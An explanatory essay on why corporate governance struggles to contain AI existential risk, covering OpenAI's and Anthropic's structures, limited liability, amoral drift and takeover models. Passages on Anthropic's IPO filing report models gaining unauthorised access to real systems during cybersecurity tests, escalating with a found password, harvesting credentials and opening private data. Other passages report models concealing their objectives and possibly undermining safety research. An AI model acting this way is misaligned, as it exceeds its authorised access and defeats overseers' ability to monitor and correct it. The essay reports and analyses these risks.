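# Why corporate governance struggles to contain existential risk from AI when profit motives are strong

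## How AI companies are governed, and the argument that their governance is too weak

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who appoints a company's directors, what goals they must pursue and who can overrule them. In most companies the rules favour investors. Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) chose different rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, where a trust with no financial stake has the right to choose most of the directors. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, trace both choices to the worry that a company that pursues only profit will make unsafe choices when they are more profitable. Legal scholars disagree about whether such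 rules can withstand pressure from investors, staff and suppliers who stand to become very rich.

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. With AI, people usually fear either that somebody will use a system to build weapons of mass destruction, or that a system far more capable than humans will pursue some goal without regard for human welfare. The standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns much of the universe into them (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter of the Harvard Law Review). AI developers also warn of such risks. In papers filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).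 *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the final version lists first the risk that the company's models will act in harmful ways nobody asked for, and admits that they have misbehaved before. The commentator Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic had played down the danger for investors (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Who decides what in an ordinary company

An ordinary American company belongs to its shareholders, who elect its directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding legal document that sets the company's purpose and share classes. The board of directors oversees the business and hires and dismisses the chief executive. Executives make the other decisions, which at an AI company include which model to train, when to release it and how many people to put on safety testing. The board may therefore hear of a risky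 choice only after executives have made it.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. They must inform themselves before making a decision and keep their private interests out of it. In a for-profit company, they owe this duty to the shareholders, who can enforce it by voting directors out or suing them. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the prevailing norm, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, is that shareholders' financial returns should take priority over safety when the two conflict.

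The norm that directors should put shareholders' interests first is weaker in court than it seems. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Suppose a board holds back a finished model for six months of safety tests and loses a large customer as a result. A shareholder who sues will probably lose, provided the directors studied the question and had no private stake in the delay. The same rule protects a board that skips the tests. A dissatisfied shareholder's better remedy is to vote for different directors.

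The law professor Matteo Gatti, writing for the online journal Jotwell in 2024, explains why giving managers so much discretion has still worked well for investors. Managers face pressure from suppliers of capital, the job market and possible buyers of the company, and much of their pay rises with the share price. Nothing comparable pushes them towards public safety, and attempts to tie pay to social goals have had little success. Discretion therefore allows a board to be cautious but doesn't remove its members' personal incentives against caution.

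### Four ways of changing the rules

The mildest change is to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens a US share sale, gives the company's stated benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware's statute sets no weights for these interests, and the business judgment rule protects whatever balance the directors choose. Only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the public purpose, so other people harmed by an unsafe model cannot. *Amoral Drift* also reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because directors of an ordinary company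 could already consider the public under the business judgment rule. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and that the form will do little to stop it.

Nonprofit control changes more, because it changes who picks the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, who usually choose their own successors and owe their duties to its charitable purpose. The nonprofit can own or control a for-profit company that raises money from investors. Accountability is weak because, if the directors neglect the charitable purpose, typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general has standing to sue.

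A trust can play a similar role to a controlling nonprofit. In an ordinary trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee to manage for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee fails them. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries, so the settlor must say who may enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that holds a special share with the right to elect directors. Its trustees, like a controlling nonprofit's directors, are mission guardians, meaning that investors do not choose them and they may put the company's mission above profit.

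The remaining device, dual-class stock, is much more common. A company issues shares with unequal votes, so that outside investors supply money while a few insiders, usually the founders, keep control with a majority of the votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41 per cent of all new listings, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have campaigned against the practice for years but have kept buying the shares. Unequal votes protect the founders' goals from investors, whether those goals are safety or winning a race.

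### The main developers at the end of 2026

OpenAI combines nonprofit control with the PBC form. In October 2025 it renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and turned its for-profit arm into a PBC, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26 per cent of the shares when the change took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that the Foundation can also stop the release of a model, but that it is not the only party that can dismiss the Group's directors.

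The Foundation may have limited independence from the company it controls. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The scorecard comes from opponents, but OpenAI openly describes the overlap and defends it as a way to avoid fragmented governance. In July 2026 the Foundation added the chief executives of two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, to both boards. By then, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

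Anthropic uses three of the devices: the PBC form, the trust and unequal votes. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote.

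The other large American developers have no mission guardians. Google belongs to Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The table shows only roughly how much control the founders of Google, xAI and Meta have, because the exact percentages change as founders sell or give away shares.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can overrule the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
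| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | The Foundation, which can replace directors and halt a model's release |
| Anthropic | PBC with publicly traded shares | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; the founders' share decides the other three | The LTBT, by removing the directors it elects; the founders, on general shareholder votes. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT |
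| Google (Alphabet) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders, with extra votes for the co-founders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founder | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders, with most votes in the founder's hands | Elon Musk |

Founders can outvote outside investors at four of the five companies. If profit still overrides safety there, shareholders' votes are probably not the main reason.

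### The argument

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, published the best-known version of the case against relying on governance in December 2023. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken Altman back within a week. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons and a warning from the episode. Put as a chain, the reasoning runs like this:

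1. Profit and safety conflict. A catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company, which makes it an externality: a cost that is missing from the company's accounts. A company that follows its accounts will spend too little on preventing it.
2. Capital goes to the company that moves faster and promises more. A developer that binds itself to caution raises less money than its rivals and falls behind them.
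3. The people who supply money, labour and computing can defeat a board without outvoting it. They can leave, or threaten to, and take the business with them.
4. So corporate governance cannot be the main safeguard against existential risk. Governments have to provide it.

As Gatti recounts it, Tallarita imagines that lawyers have written a perfect contract that stops a company from pursuing profit. The contract works, but the company still loses because investors prefer a competitor that is vaguer about whether it will pay them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly argue that it does no good for one laboratory to move cautiously if Microsoft or Google does not. On this view, better drafting inside one company cannot solve the problem, because investors can choose a different company.

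Anthropic's listing is some evidence to the contrary. By Zinner's figures, the share sale and an accompanying private placement totaled about $107 billion, before the banks' option to buy more, and the buyers knew they would have almost no say in how the company was run. Investors will evidently fund a company they cannot control. But the shares carry a full claim on its profits, so the sale leaves open whether the same investors would have paid as much for a company that limited their gains, which is the case Tallarita's argument depends on.

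The claim about suppliers and staff rests mostly on OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees. Tallarita likened this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and argued that if a rival can hire away the talent and knowledge, the charter restricts only what is left of the company. *Amoral Drift* relies on the point even more and coins the word "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who has a large stake in future profits and also provides something the company cannot do without. The paper acknowledges that its account of what motivated people in 2023 is speculative. Anthropic has similar dependencies. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought non-voting shares in November 2026, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but cautions that this does not show that anyone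 has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

The final step of the argument needs an extra premise, which Tallarita takes from the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can provide for every event, so corporate governance settles who holds the residual right of control, meaning the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. That right works for a factory, which its owner can close, but the right to switch off an AI system is useless if the system has become uncontrollable. This is a good reason to distrust a board as the last line of defence. It applies equally to a government that waits too long, so the case for public control depends on the government acting earlier than a board would. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that this will be easy, because regulators know less than the companies, the companies may capture them, research can move abroad, and governments may join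 a military race of their own.

Tallarita offers five practical lessons, which Gavin Hinks summarised for Board Agenda in December 2023. The first is that a company serious about a social purpose has to constrain both its investors and its executives, because traditional governance will not. The second is that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, a tendency that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. Tallarita allowed that a watertight design might exist but knew of nobody who had produced one. The third is that directors who are independent of investors and executives still need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, because they may not gain from safety any more than they do from profit. That reason could perhaps come from outside scrutiny of their decisions or from incentives tied to the goal. The fourth lesson is to make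 safety profitable, and the fifth is to choose directors who see the risks differently from the developers.

The advice to make safety profitable is in slight tension with the claim that safety and profit conflict. Tallarita acknowledges this, calling an alliance with the profit motive the best hope for private governance of AI safety "if such a thing is achievable at all". Tallarita therefore warns that good governance can help during a transition but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", and wanted legal controls like those governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

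Some critics of this argument think a well-designed structure can withstand the pressure for profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein find that the OpenAI and Anthropic models could still have merit, and point to foundation-controlled European companies, which generally perform about as well as ordinary ones. Other critics fear that mission guardians may do too much, because a board that chooses its own successors and answers to no shareholder can hold back valuable technology out of excessive caution, or misread its mission with nobody able to correct it.

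## Why the most profitable level of safety is lower than society needs

An AI company pays for all of its own caution, in researchers' wages, computing time and sales lost by releasing late. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, so the company will spend too little on safety, much as a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will install too few filters. But while a factory's smoke rarely does more damage than the factory is worth, an AI catastrophe could do hundreds of times more damage than the company is worth, and company law would spare the owners from paying for nearly all of it.

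Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares and nothing more. The worst financial result for them is a share price of zero, whether the harm is twice the company's value or a thousand times. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a company takes too little care. This is because, as the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out, a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's point to young companies that sell AI legal services, but the point also holds for a giant company if the harm is large enough.

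### An illustrative example

This example uses made-up numbers. A company worth $1.5 trillion can release a new model now or test it for several more months. Releasing it now earns an extra $50 billion but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $500 trillion, roughly four years of global output. The extra tests would remove that risk.

The company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. Early release leaves it $48.5 billion better off on average. The world's expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $500 trillion, or $500 billion, which is ten times the $50 billion the release earns. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, in billions of dollars.

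| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | World's expected loss | Company's net result | World's net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 0.015 | 5 | +50 | +45 |
| 0.01% | 0.15 | 50 | +49.9 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 500 | +48.5 | −450 |
| 1% | 15 | 5,000 | +35 | −4,950 |
| 5% | 75 | 25,000 | −25 | −24,950 |

The highest chance of catastrophe each should accept is the gain divided by the most it can lose. For the company, that is $50 billion divided by $1.5 trillion, or 3.3 per cent. For the world, it is 0.01 per cent. If the chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 30, the release is good for the company and bad for the world.

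A gain of $50 billion is probably too high. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the company would take about nine months to bring in $50 billion. With a gain of $5 billion, both stopping points fall to a tenth of what they were, but the company still accepts a risk 333 times larger than the world should. That ratio is the harm divided by the company's value, so it doesn't depend on how much the release earns.

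The same applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a test costs $1 billion and halves the risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. It reduces the expected harm to the world by $250 billion, but it reduces the company's own expected loss by only $750 million. That is less than the test costs, so a company that cares only about profit will skip it.

The example leaves out people who would gain from an early release but own no shares. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors AI could bring "cures for major diseases within reach", and customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If outsiders gained $450 billion from having the model a few months sooner, the release would break even for the world at a 0.1 per cent risk. For very small risks, a company might even be too cautious. But a delay only postpones those gains, whereas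 extinction is permanent, and $500 trillion is a low estimate of the loss.

Abolishing limited liability wouldn't close the gap either. Victims could then take everything the shareholders owned, but the shareholders of one company own far less than $500 trillion.

### Why courts cannot correct this afterwards

When a company causes ordinary harm, the victim sues, the company pays for the damage, and other companies take more care. This can work for AI accidents up to a fairly large size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes testing whether a leading AI company could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers could mostly or wholly cover. Anthropic could, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

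The threat of damages deters a company less as the potential harm grows. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing in Noema, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would then have no financial reason to care whether more people died. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

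If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to sue, judge the case or pay damages. Governments have stepped in as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear power, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that they too are judgment-proof against existential risks. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that cases where nobody can pay make up most of the total danger. In the illustrative numbers, a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion accident is an expected harm of $200 million, far less than the $500 billion from the catastrophe.

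Weil would still make lawsuits central to AI policy, with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that liability will work poorly if no smaller accident comes first as a warning.

### Whose job it is to prevent the harm

If courts come too late, somebody has to prevent the harm, and economists have long disagreed about whether that should be the company. In a 1970 article in the New York Times Magazine, Milton Friedman argued that an executive works for the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which generally means "to make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules" of law and ethical custom. In his view, individuals can then give their share of the profits to good causes, and governments can deal with the damage. Chicago Booth's *Where Friedman was wrong* describes this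 as the dominant view in finance and law.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that directors should serve the shareholders, but they deny that shareholders want only money. People pay more for electric cars and free-range chicken because they care about the effects. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage should want a company they partly own to do the same.

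Whether the company or its shareholders should do the spending depends on whether the harm is separable from the business, meaning that someone else can undo it just as cheaply. Charity is separable, because shareholders can give away their dividends as effectively as a board can give away profits. Hart and Zingales contrast this with Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines like those used in mass shootings. Not selling the magazines might well be more efficient than having shareholders spend the profit on gun control. *Amoral Drift* makes the same point about coal, which is cheaper to leave unburned than to burn and later scrub the pollution out of the air.

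Hart and Zingales turn this into a small model. A founder must choose between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage to outsiders. The founder gives that damage a weight λ (lambda), which is 0 for someone who cares only about money and 1 for someone who counts other people's losses in full. The founder picks the clean action if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage

If being clean costs the company exactly as much as the damage it prevents, as with a gift to charity, the right-hand side is 1 and nobody chooses to be clean. This is Friedman's conclusion, which Hart and Zingales treat as a special case.

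In the illustrative example, the early release is the dirty action. It earns $48.5 billion more, after the company's own expected loss, and costs everyone else an expected $498.5 billion. The ratio of that gain to others' loss is just under 0.1, so a founder who gave strangers' losses a tenth of the weight they gave money would wait for the tests. At a 1 per cent risk, a weight of less than 0.01 would be enough. A little concern for others would therefore stop the worst gambles, provided that the people in charge believe the numbers.

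Shareholders would vote the same way as a founder with the same λ, because the size of a person's holding cancels out of the formula. But Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to the damage only when they feel responsible for the decision, so they will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if they had no part in making it dirty, and a takeover bidder can exploit this.

AI safety mostly fits Hart and Zingales's description, though some harms are separable. Taxes or gifts can support a worker who loses a job to AI. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Such money could help. Misuse is also partly separable, since outsiders can stockpile vaccines and repair vulnerable software. But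 outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the company's permission, and donations cannot reverse an extinction.

Leaving the harm to government is a better argument, because a government can prevent the damage instead of undoing it, by requiring the tests or forbidding the release. But Hart and Zingales have little faith in the political process, and they add that some goals, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. Preventing the release of models that might escape control is probably another such goal, since even the developers cannot yet measure that risk reliably. Where political change is hard, Hart and Zingales consider action by companies a reasonable substitute.

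Hart and Zingales disagree with Tallarita less than they seem to. They argue that a company may properly give up profit for safety if its owners want it to, while Tallarita doubts that it will keep doing so. Hart and Zingales also concede that ethical aims are hard to measure, which lets managers pass off their own interests as ethics.

### Owners and executives would die too

The analysis so far treats the company's owners as if they could lose only money. But they would also die in an extinction, and that might make them careful.

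Executives' own risk of dying doesn't make them careful enough when the probability is low. In assessing safety rules, US agencies value preventing one expected death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, a 0.1 per cent risk of death is worth $10,000. An executive who owns 1 per cent of the company in the example would gain $485 million from the early release. Even if this executive valued their own life at $1 billion, about a hundred times the agencies' figure, the risk would count for $1 million, far less than the gain. To refuse on selfish grounds alone, the executive would have to value their life at $485 billion.

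By the same calculation, anyone with less than about $300,000 of the company's stock would gain under $10,000 and should oppose the release even out of pure self-interest. The danger comes from people with large stakes, who are also the most likely to make the decision.

This incentive may be weaker than the sum suggests, because a rich person gets little use out of another $485 million, and founders who give away 80 per cent of their wealth would keep only about $97 million of it. But that is still far more than $1 million, and someone who expects a donation to do great good may want the money just as badly.

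Investors with diversified portfolios have a better reason for caution. Hart and Zingales note that they care more about the total value of the market than about any one firm. Suppose all the world's listed companies are worth $150 trillion and the catastrophe would wipe them out. An investor who owned part of each would want to stop at a risk of about 0.03 per cent, a hundredth of the level at which the company would stop. But these investors have little say at most of the leading developers, because the founders can outvote them, and founders usually have much of their wealth in one company.

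Many executives may not believe in the risk. A person who puts it at one in a billion will ignore it, however much they value their life. People who profit from a release also have a motive to believe it is safe. Hart and Zingales mention research suggesting that people sometimes avoid learning about the effects of a choice so they can choose selfishly.

But disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent.

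Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole. Someone who thought a single release carried a 10 per cent risk of death would presumably refuse to make it for any sum. But an executive who expects rivals to build the same thing anyway will think holding back one model removes only a small part of the danger and gives up all of the profit. Resignations may also leave a company with staff who worry less.

### Which kinds of safety customers will pay for

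Safety can also be profitable. A business that gives an AI system access to its files wants one that will not leak them, and a developer with a reputation for care should win such customers. Tallarita's advice to make safety profitable relies on this demand.

Anthropic mentions its commitment to AI safety on the cover page of its October 2026 filing, so it evidently didn't expect the commitment to scare investors away. In the risk section, it also treats safety failures as bad for business. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe events that could damage the company's "reputation and brand" or its finances. Any corporate customer would worry about the disclosure, reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used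 a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The filing also describes safety as a potential cost. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It listed its position on AI safety as a possible cause of "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

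Anthropic lost a very large customer, the US government, because it kept to limits on how its models could be used. It refused to let the government use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute was about what customers may do with a model rather than about extinction.

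Anthropic told investors that some of the worry about existential risk comes from inside the company. It called its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "incomplete" and said that people had already bypassed them. Its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

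The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing for Meta's listing. Length alone is poor evidence of caution, because a long list of warnings also helps to protect a company from investors' lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for covering the losses AI could cause Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, which is close to the definition of an externality. A prospectus is legally required to focus on risks to investors, so even a very candid one gives investors little information about the harm that limited liability spares them from paying for.

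Customers will pay to avoid harms that they notice and that fall on them, such as leaked data, broken code or an agent that ignores instructions. Preventing these harms probably lowers the risk of catastrophe too, because a model that reliably obeys a business customer is also less likely to escape control. But a customer who switches to a safer developer pays the full price difference and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, because everyone bears the risk. People do sometimes pay extra to reduce shared harms, as in Hart and Zingales's example of electric cars, but few would pay what the reduction is worth to the world. Customers also can't reward safety they cannot see. If a model behaves well for years before failing catastrophically, buyers can't distinguish it during those years from one that will never fail. And someone who wants help with a biological weapon prefers the product with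 weaker safeguards.

Even honest customers may want the model before it is safe. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has already promised delivery and reserved computing capacity for a launch when its safety team asks for more tests. Sharma suggests that before any launch, the board should have the finance chief calculate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and staff pay. A board will find it much harder to agree to a delay if it has set aside no money for one.

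## How share markets wear down a company's social purpose

Even if a company's owners are willing to give up some profit to avoid harming strangers, the company may still do the harm after they sell it. Hart and Zingales explained how in a 2017 paper that introduced the term "amoral drift". In their account, this can happen without anyone becoming greedier, and requires only a large number of shareholders and a bidder who offers to buy them out.

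### Why shareholders with a conscience would sell

Hart and Zingales return to their choice between a clean action, which earns π_clean, and a dirty one, which earns more, π_dirty, but damages outsiders. Investors expect the board to stay clean, so the whole company is worth π_clean on the market. A bidder who cares only about money then offers a price p, where

π_clean < p < π_dirty

The bidder promises to buy any shares that holders offer, however few. It also announces that once it owns more than half the company's shares, it will force the remaining holders to sell at a price below p (a "freeze-out"). If everyone sells, the bidder makes π_dirty − p.

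Suppose a share is worth $100 if the company stays clean and $130 if it turns dirty. A bidder offers $120 and sets a freeze-out price of $101.

| | Holder sells | Holder keeps the share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid fails | $120, and she can buy the share back for $100 | A share worth $100 |
| Bid succeeds | $120 | $101 |

The shareholder makes more money by selling in both cases, so only her conscience could stop her. She gives the damage a moral weight λ, but this affects her decision only to the extent that she feels responsible for the damage. In a takeover, how responsible she feels depends on the chance that her own decision determines the outcome.

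To continue this illustrative example, suppose a million people own 50 shares each, so each gains about $1,000 by selling. The dirty plan will do $5 billion of harm. Every holder gives that harm a weight of 0.1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. The moral cost that each feels is

0.1 × $5 billion × 0.000001 = $500

Everyone sells. Together they gain $1 billion, and the bidder makes another $500 million, from a change that costs other people $5 billion.

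Now suppose ten people own the same company and care about strangers exactly as much as the million small holders did. Each gains $100 million by selling, but each has a 0.3 chance of being decisive. Each therefore weighs the expected harm to strangers at 0.1 × $5 billion × 0.3, or $150 million. That is more than the gain, so they refuse to sell.

The small shareholders would also have voted to refuse if given the chance. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome, because a vote matters only when it is decisive. Each shareholder would then weigh a $1,000 gain against a felt cost of $500 million, or about $400 million if she gives the other shareholders' gains the same moral weight as the harm.

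This result depends on how much of the harm a small holder feels responsible for. In the 2017 paper, she counts the harm only in proportion to her shares, so in this example she would vote against the sale only if λ were above 0.2. In *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022), she counts the whole effect on other people, as she does in this example. She sells to the bidder under either assumption.

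The example also depends on how likely one shareholder's choice is to decide the bid. If that chance were two in a million, the felt cost of selling would equal the gain. If each of the million holders tossed a coin to decide whether to sell, the chance would be about one in 1,250 and the felt cost about $400,000, so nobody would want to sell. But if each of the others had even a 51 per cent chance of selling, the bid would be practically certain to succeed and one shareholder's choice would hardly matter. The argument therefore works best when shareholders already expect the bid to succeed.

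### Why the drift goes one way

Hart and Zingales think generous bidders will not clean up dirty companies, even though selfish bidders can make clean ones dirty. For example, a company might earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution when it could earn $100 and cause none. A shareholder with a λ above 5/6 would vote to clean it up. But an outsider would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth only $100 once it was clean. Each person who wants the company cleaned up would prefer somebody else to take that loss.

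This relies on the rather bleak assumption that people get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm they did not cause. Hart and Zingales admit that this is debatable, and cite an earlier model in which generous bidders do buy dirty companies. They also consider shareholders who follow Immanuel Kant in asking what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These shareholders would turn down many harmful bids, but they would also never free-ride on anyone, which would contradict most of economics.

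### How boards change without a takeover

A board that wants to stay independent can anticipate a bid and adopt the dirty plan itself. The share price then rises from $100 to $130, which leaves the bidder nothing to gain. The directors keep their seats, but outsiders suffer the same harm as they would after a takeover. The possibility of a bid can therefore change how a company behaves even if nobody ever tries to buy it.

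Hart and Zingales thought the threat of hostile takeovers had weakened by 2017, and hostile bids had become rare. Delaware courts had made it hard to freeze out shareholders at a price far below the original offer. Many boards could also use a poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if one buyer accumulates too much. A bidder then has to win over the board or replace it through a shareholder vote.

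If a bidder can't force out the remaining shareholders at a low price, small shareholders have a selfish reason to refuse its offer. One who keeps her share while the others sell will have a stake in the dirty company worth $130, instead of $120 in cash. Bond and Levit (2026), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, show that this can protect the public. In their model, a bid that leaves shareholders worse off on balance always fails if the bidder cares only about money and the shareholders care about the harm whether or not they still own shares.

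The protection weakens if shareholders mainly dislike owning a harmful company, because they then have an extra reason to sell, which is to avoid being left holding its shares. Bond and Levit's example is Vectura, a British maker of inhaled medicines that the tobacco company Philip Morris International bought in 2021. Thirty-five health organisations warned against the sale, but Philip Morris won with support from many funds that had promised not to invest in tobacco.

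The Irish Times' *Tobacco group Philip Morris wins control of inhaler company Vectura* reports that owners of 45.6 per cent of the shares accepted the offer, and that Philip Morris had bought another 29.2 per cent. A fund barred from owning tobacco shares could hardly have remained a minority shareholder. But BBC's *Vectura* reports that the board backed the sale unanimously and that Philip Morris's offer of £1.65 a share was higher than a rival bid from the private equity group Carlyle, so an ordinary preference for more money explains the result about as well as such restrictions do.

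### What directors think the law requires

Boards may also drift from a company's social purpose without a takeover bid, because directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize the value of the shares. As head of the company Turing, Martin Shkreli raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and defended the increase by citing this duty. Hart and Zingales called such beliefs mistaken and argued that Shkreli could safely have kept the price down by pointing to the damage an increase would do to Turing's reputation.

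Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks directors have less choice. The National Law Review quotes his view that they "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other people only as a means to it. In their 2022 paper, Hart and Zingales themselves took the legal danger more seriously, citing a 2010 case about the classified ads site craigslist, whose founders ran it partly as a public service. eBay owned some of the shares, and the Delaware court held that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for stockholders.

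The two positions differ less in practice than in theory, because the business judgment rule protects a board that says its socially minded decisions are good for business. Hart and Zingales object that this forces managers to lie. Costco's managers could stop giving antibiotics to chickens if they claimed that this would raise long-run profits. Their legal position would be weaker if they said openly that it would cost money but protect the public, so they cannot discuss the choice honestly with shareholders.

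US pension law requires people who manage retirement savings to act only for the benefit of savers, and in 2014 the Supreme Court interpreted "benefits" to mean financial ones. Large fund companies therefore promise to vote for long-term value. As a result, a saver who would accept a lower return to prevent a disaster may own shares through a fund that votes for the higher return.

Hart and Zingales cite 2021 research by the economists Shive and Forester, who found that private companies curb pollution more than listed ones. The finding is consistent with amoral drift, although companies that stay private may differ from listed ones in other ways too.

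### Twitter's sale to Elon Musk

Twitter had spent years promising to look after its employees, limit hateful content and respect human rights when Elon Musk, already its largest shareholder, offered to buy it in April 2022. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) describes how the board first adopted a poison pill and then, once Musk had shown that he could pay, agreed to sell at $54.20 a share. That was 38 per cent above the price of $39.31 before news of a deal, a premium worth about $10.3 billion to shareholders other than Musk.

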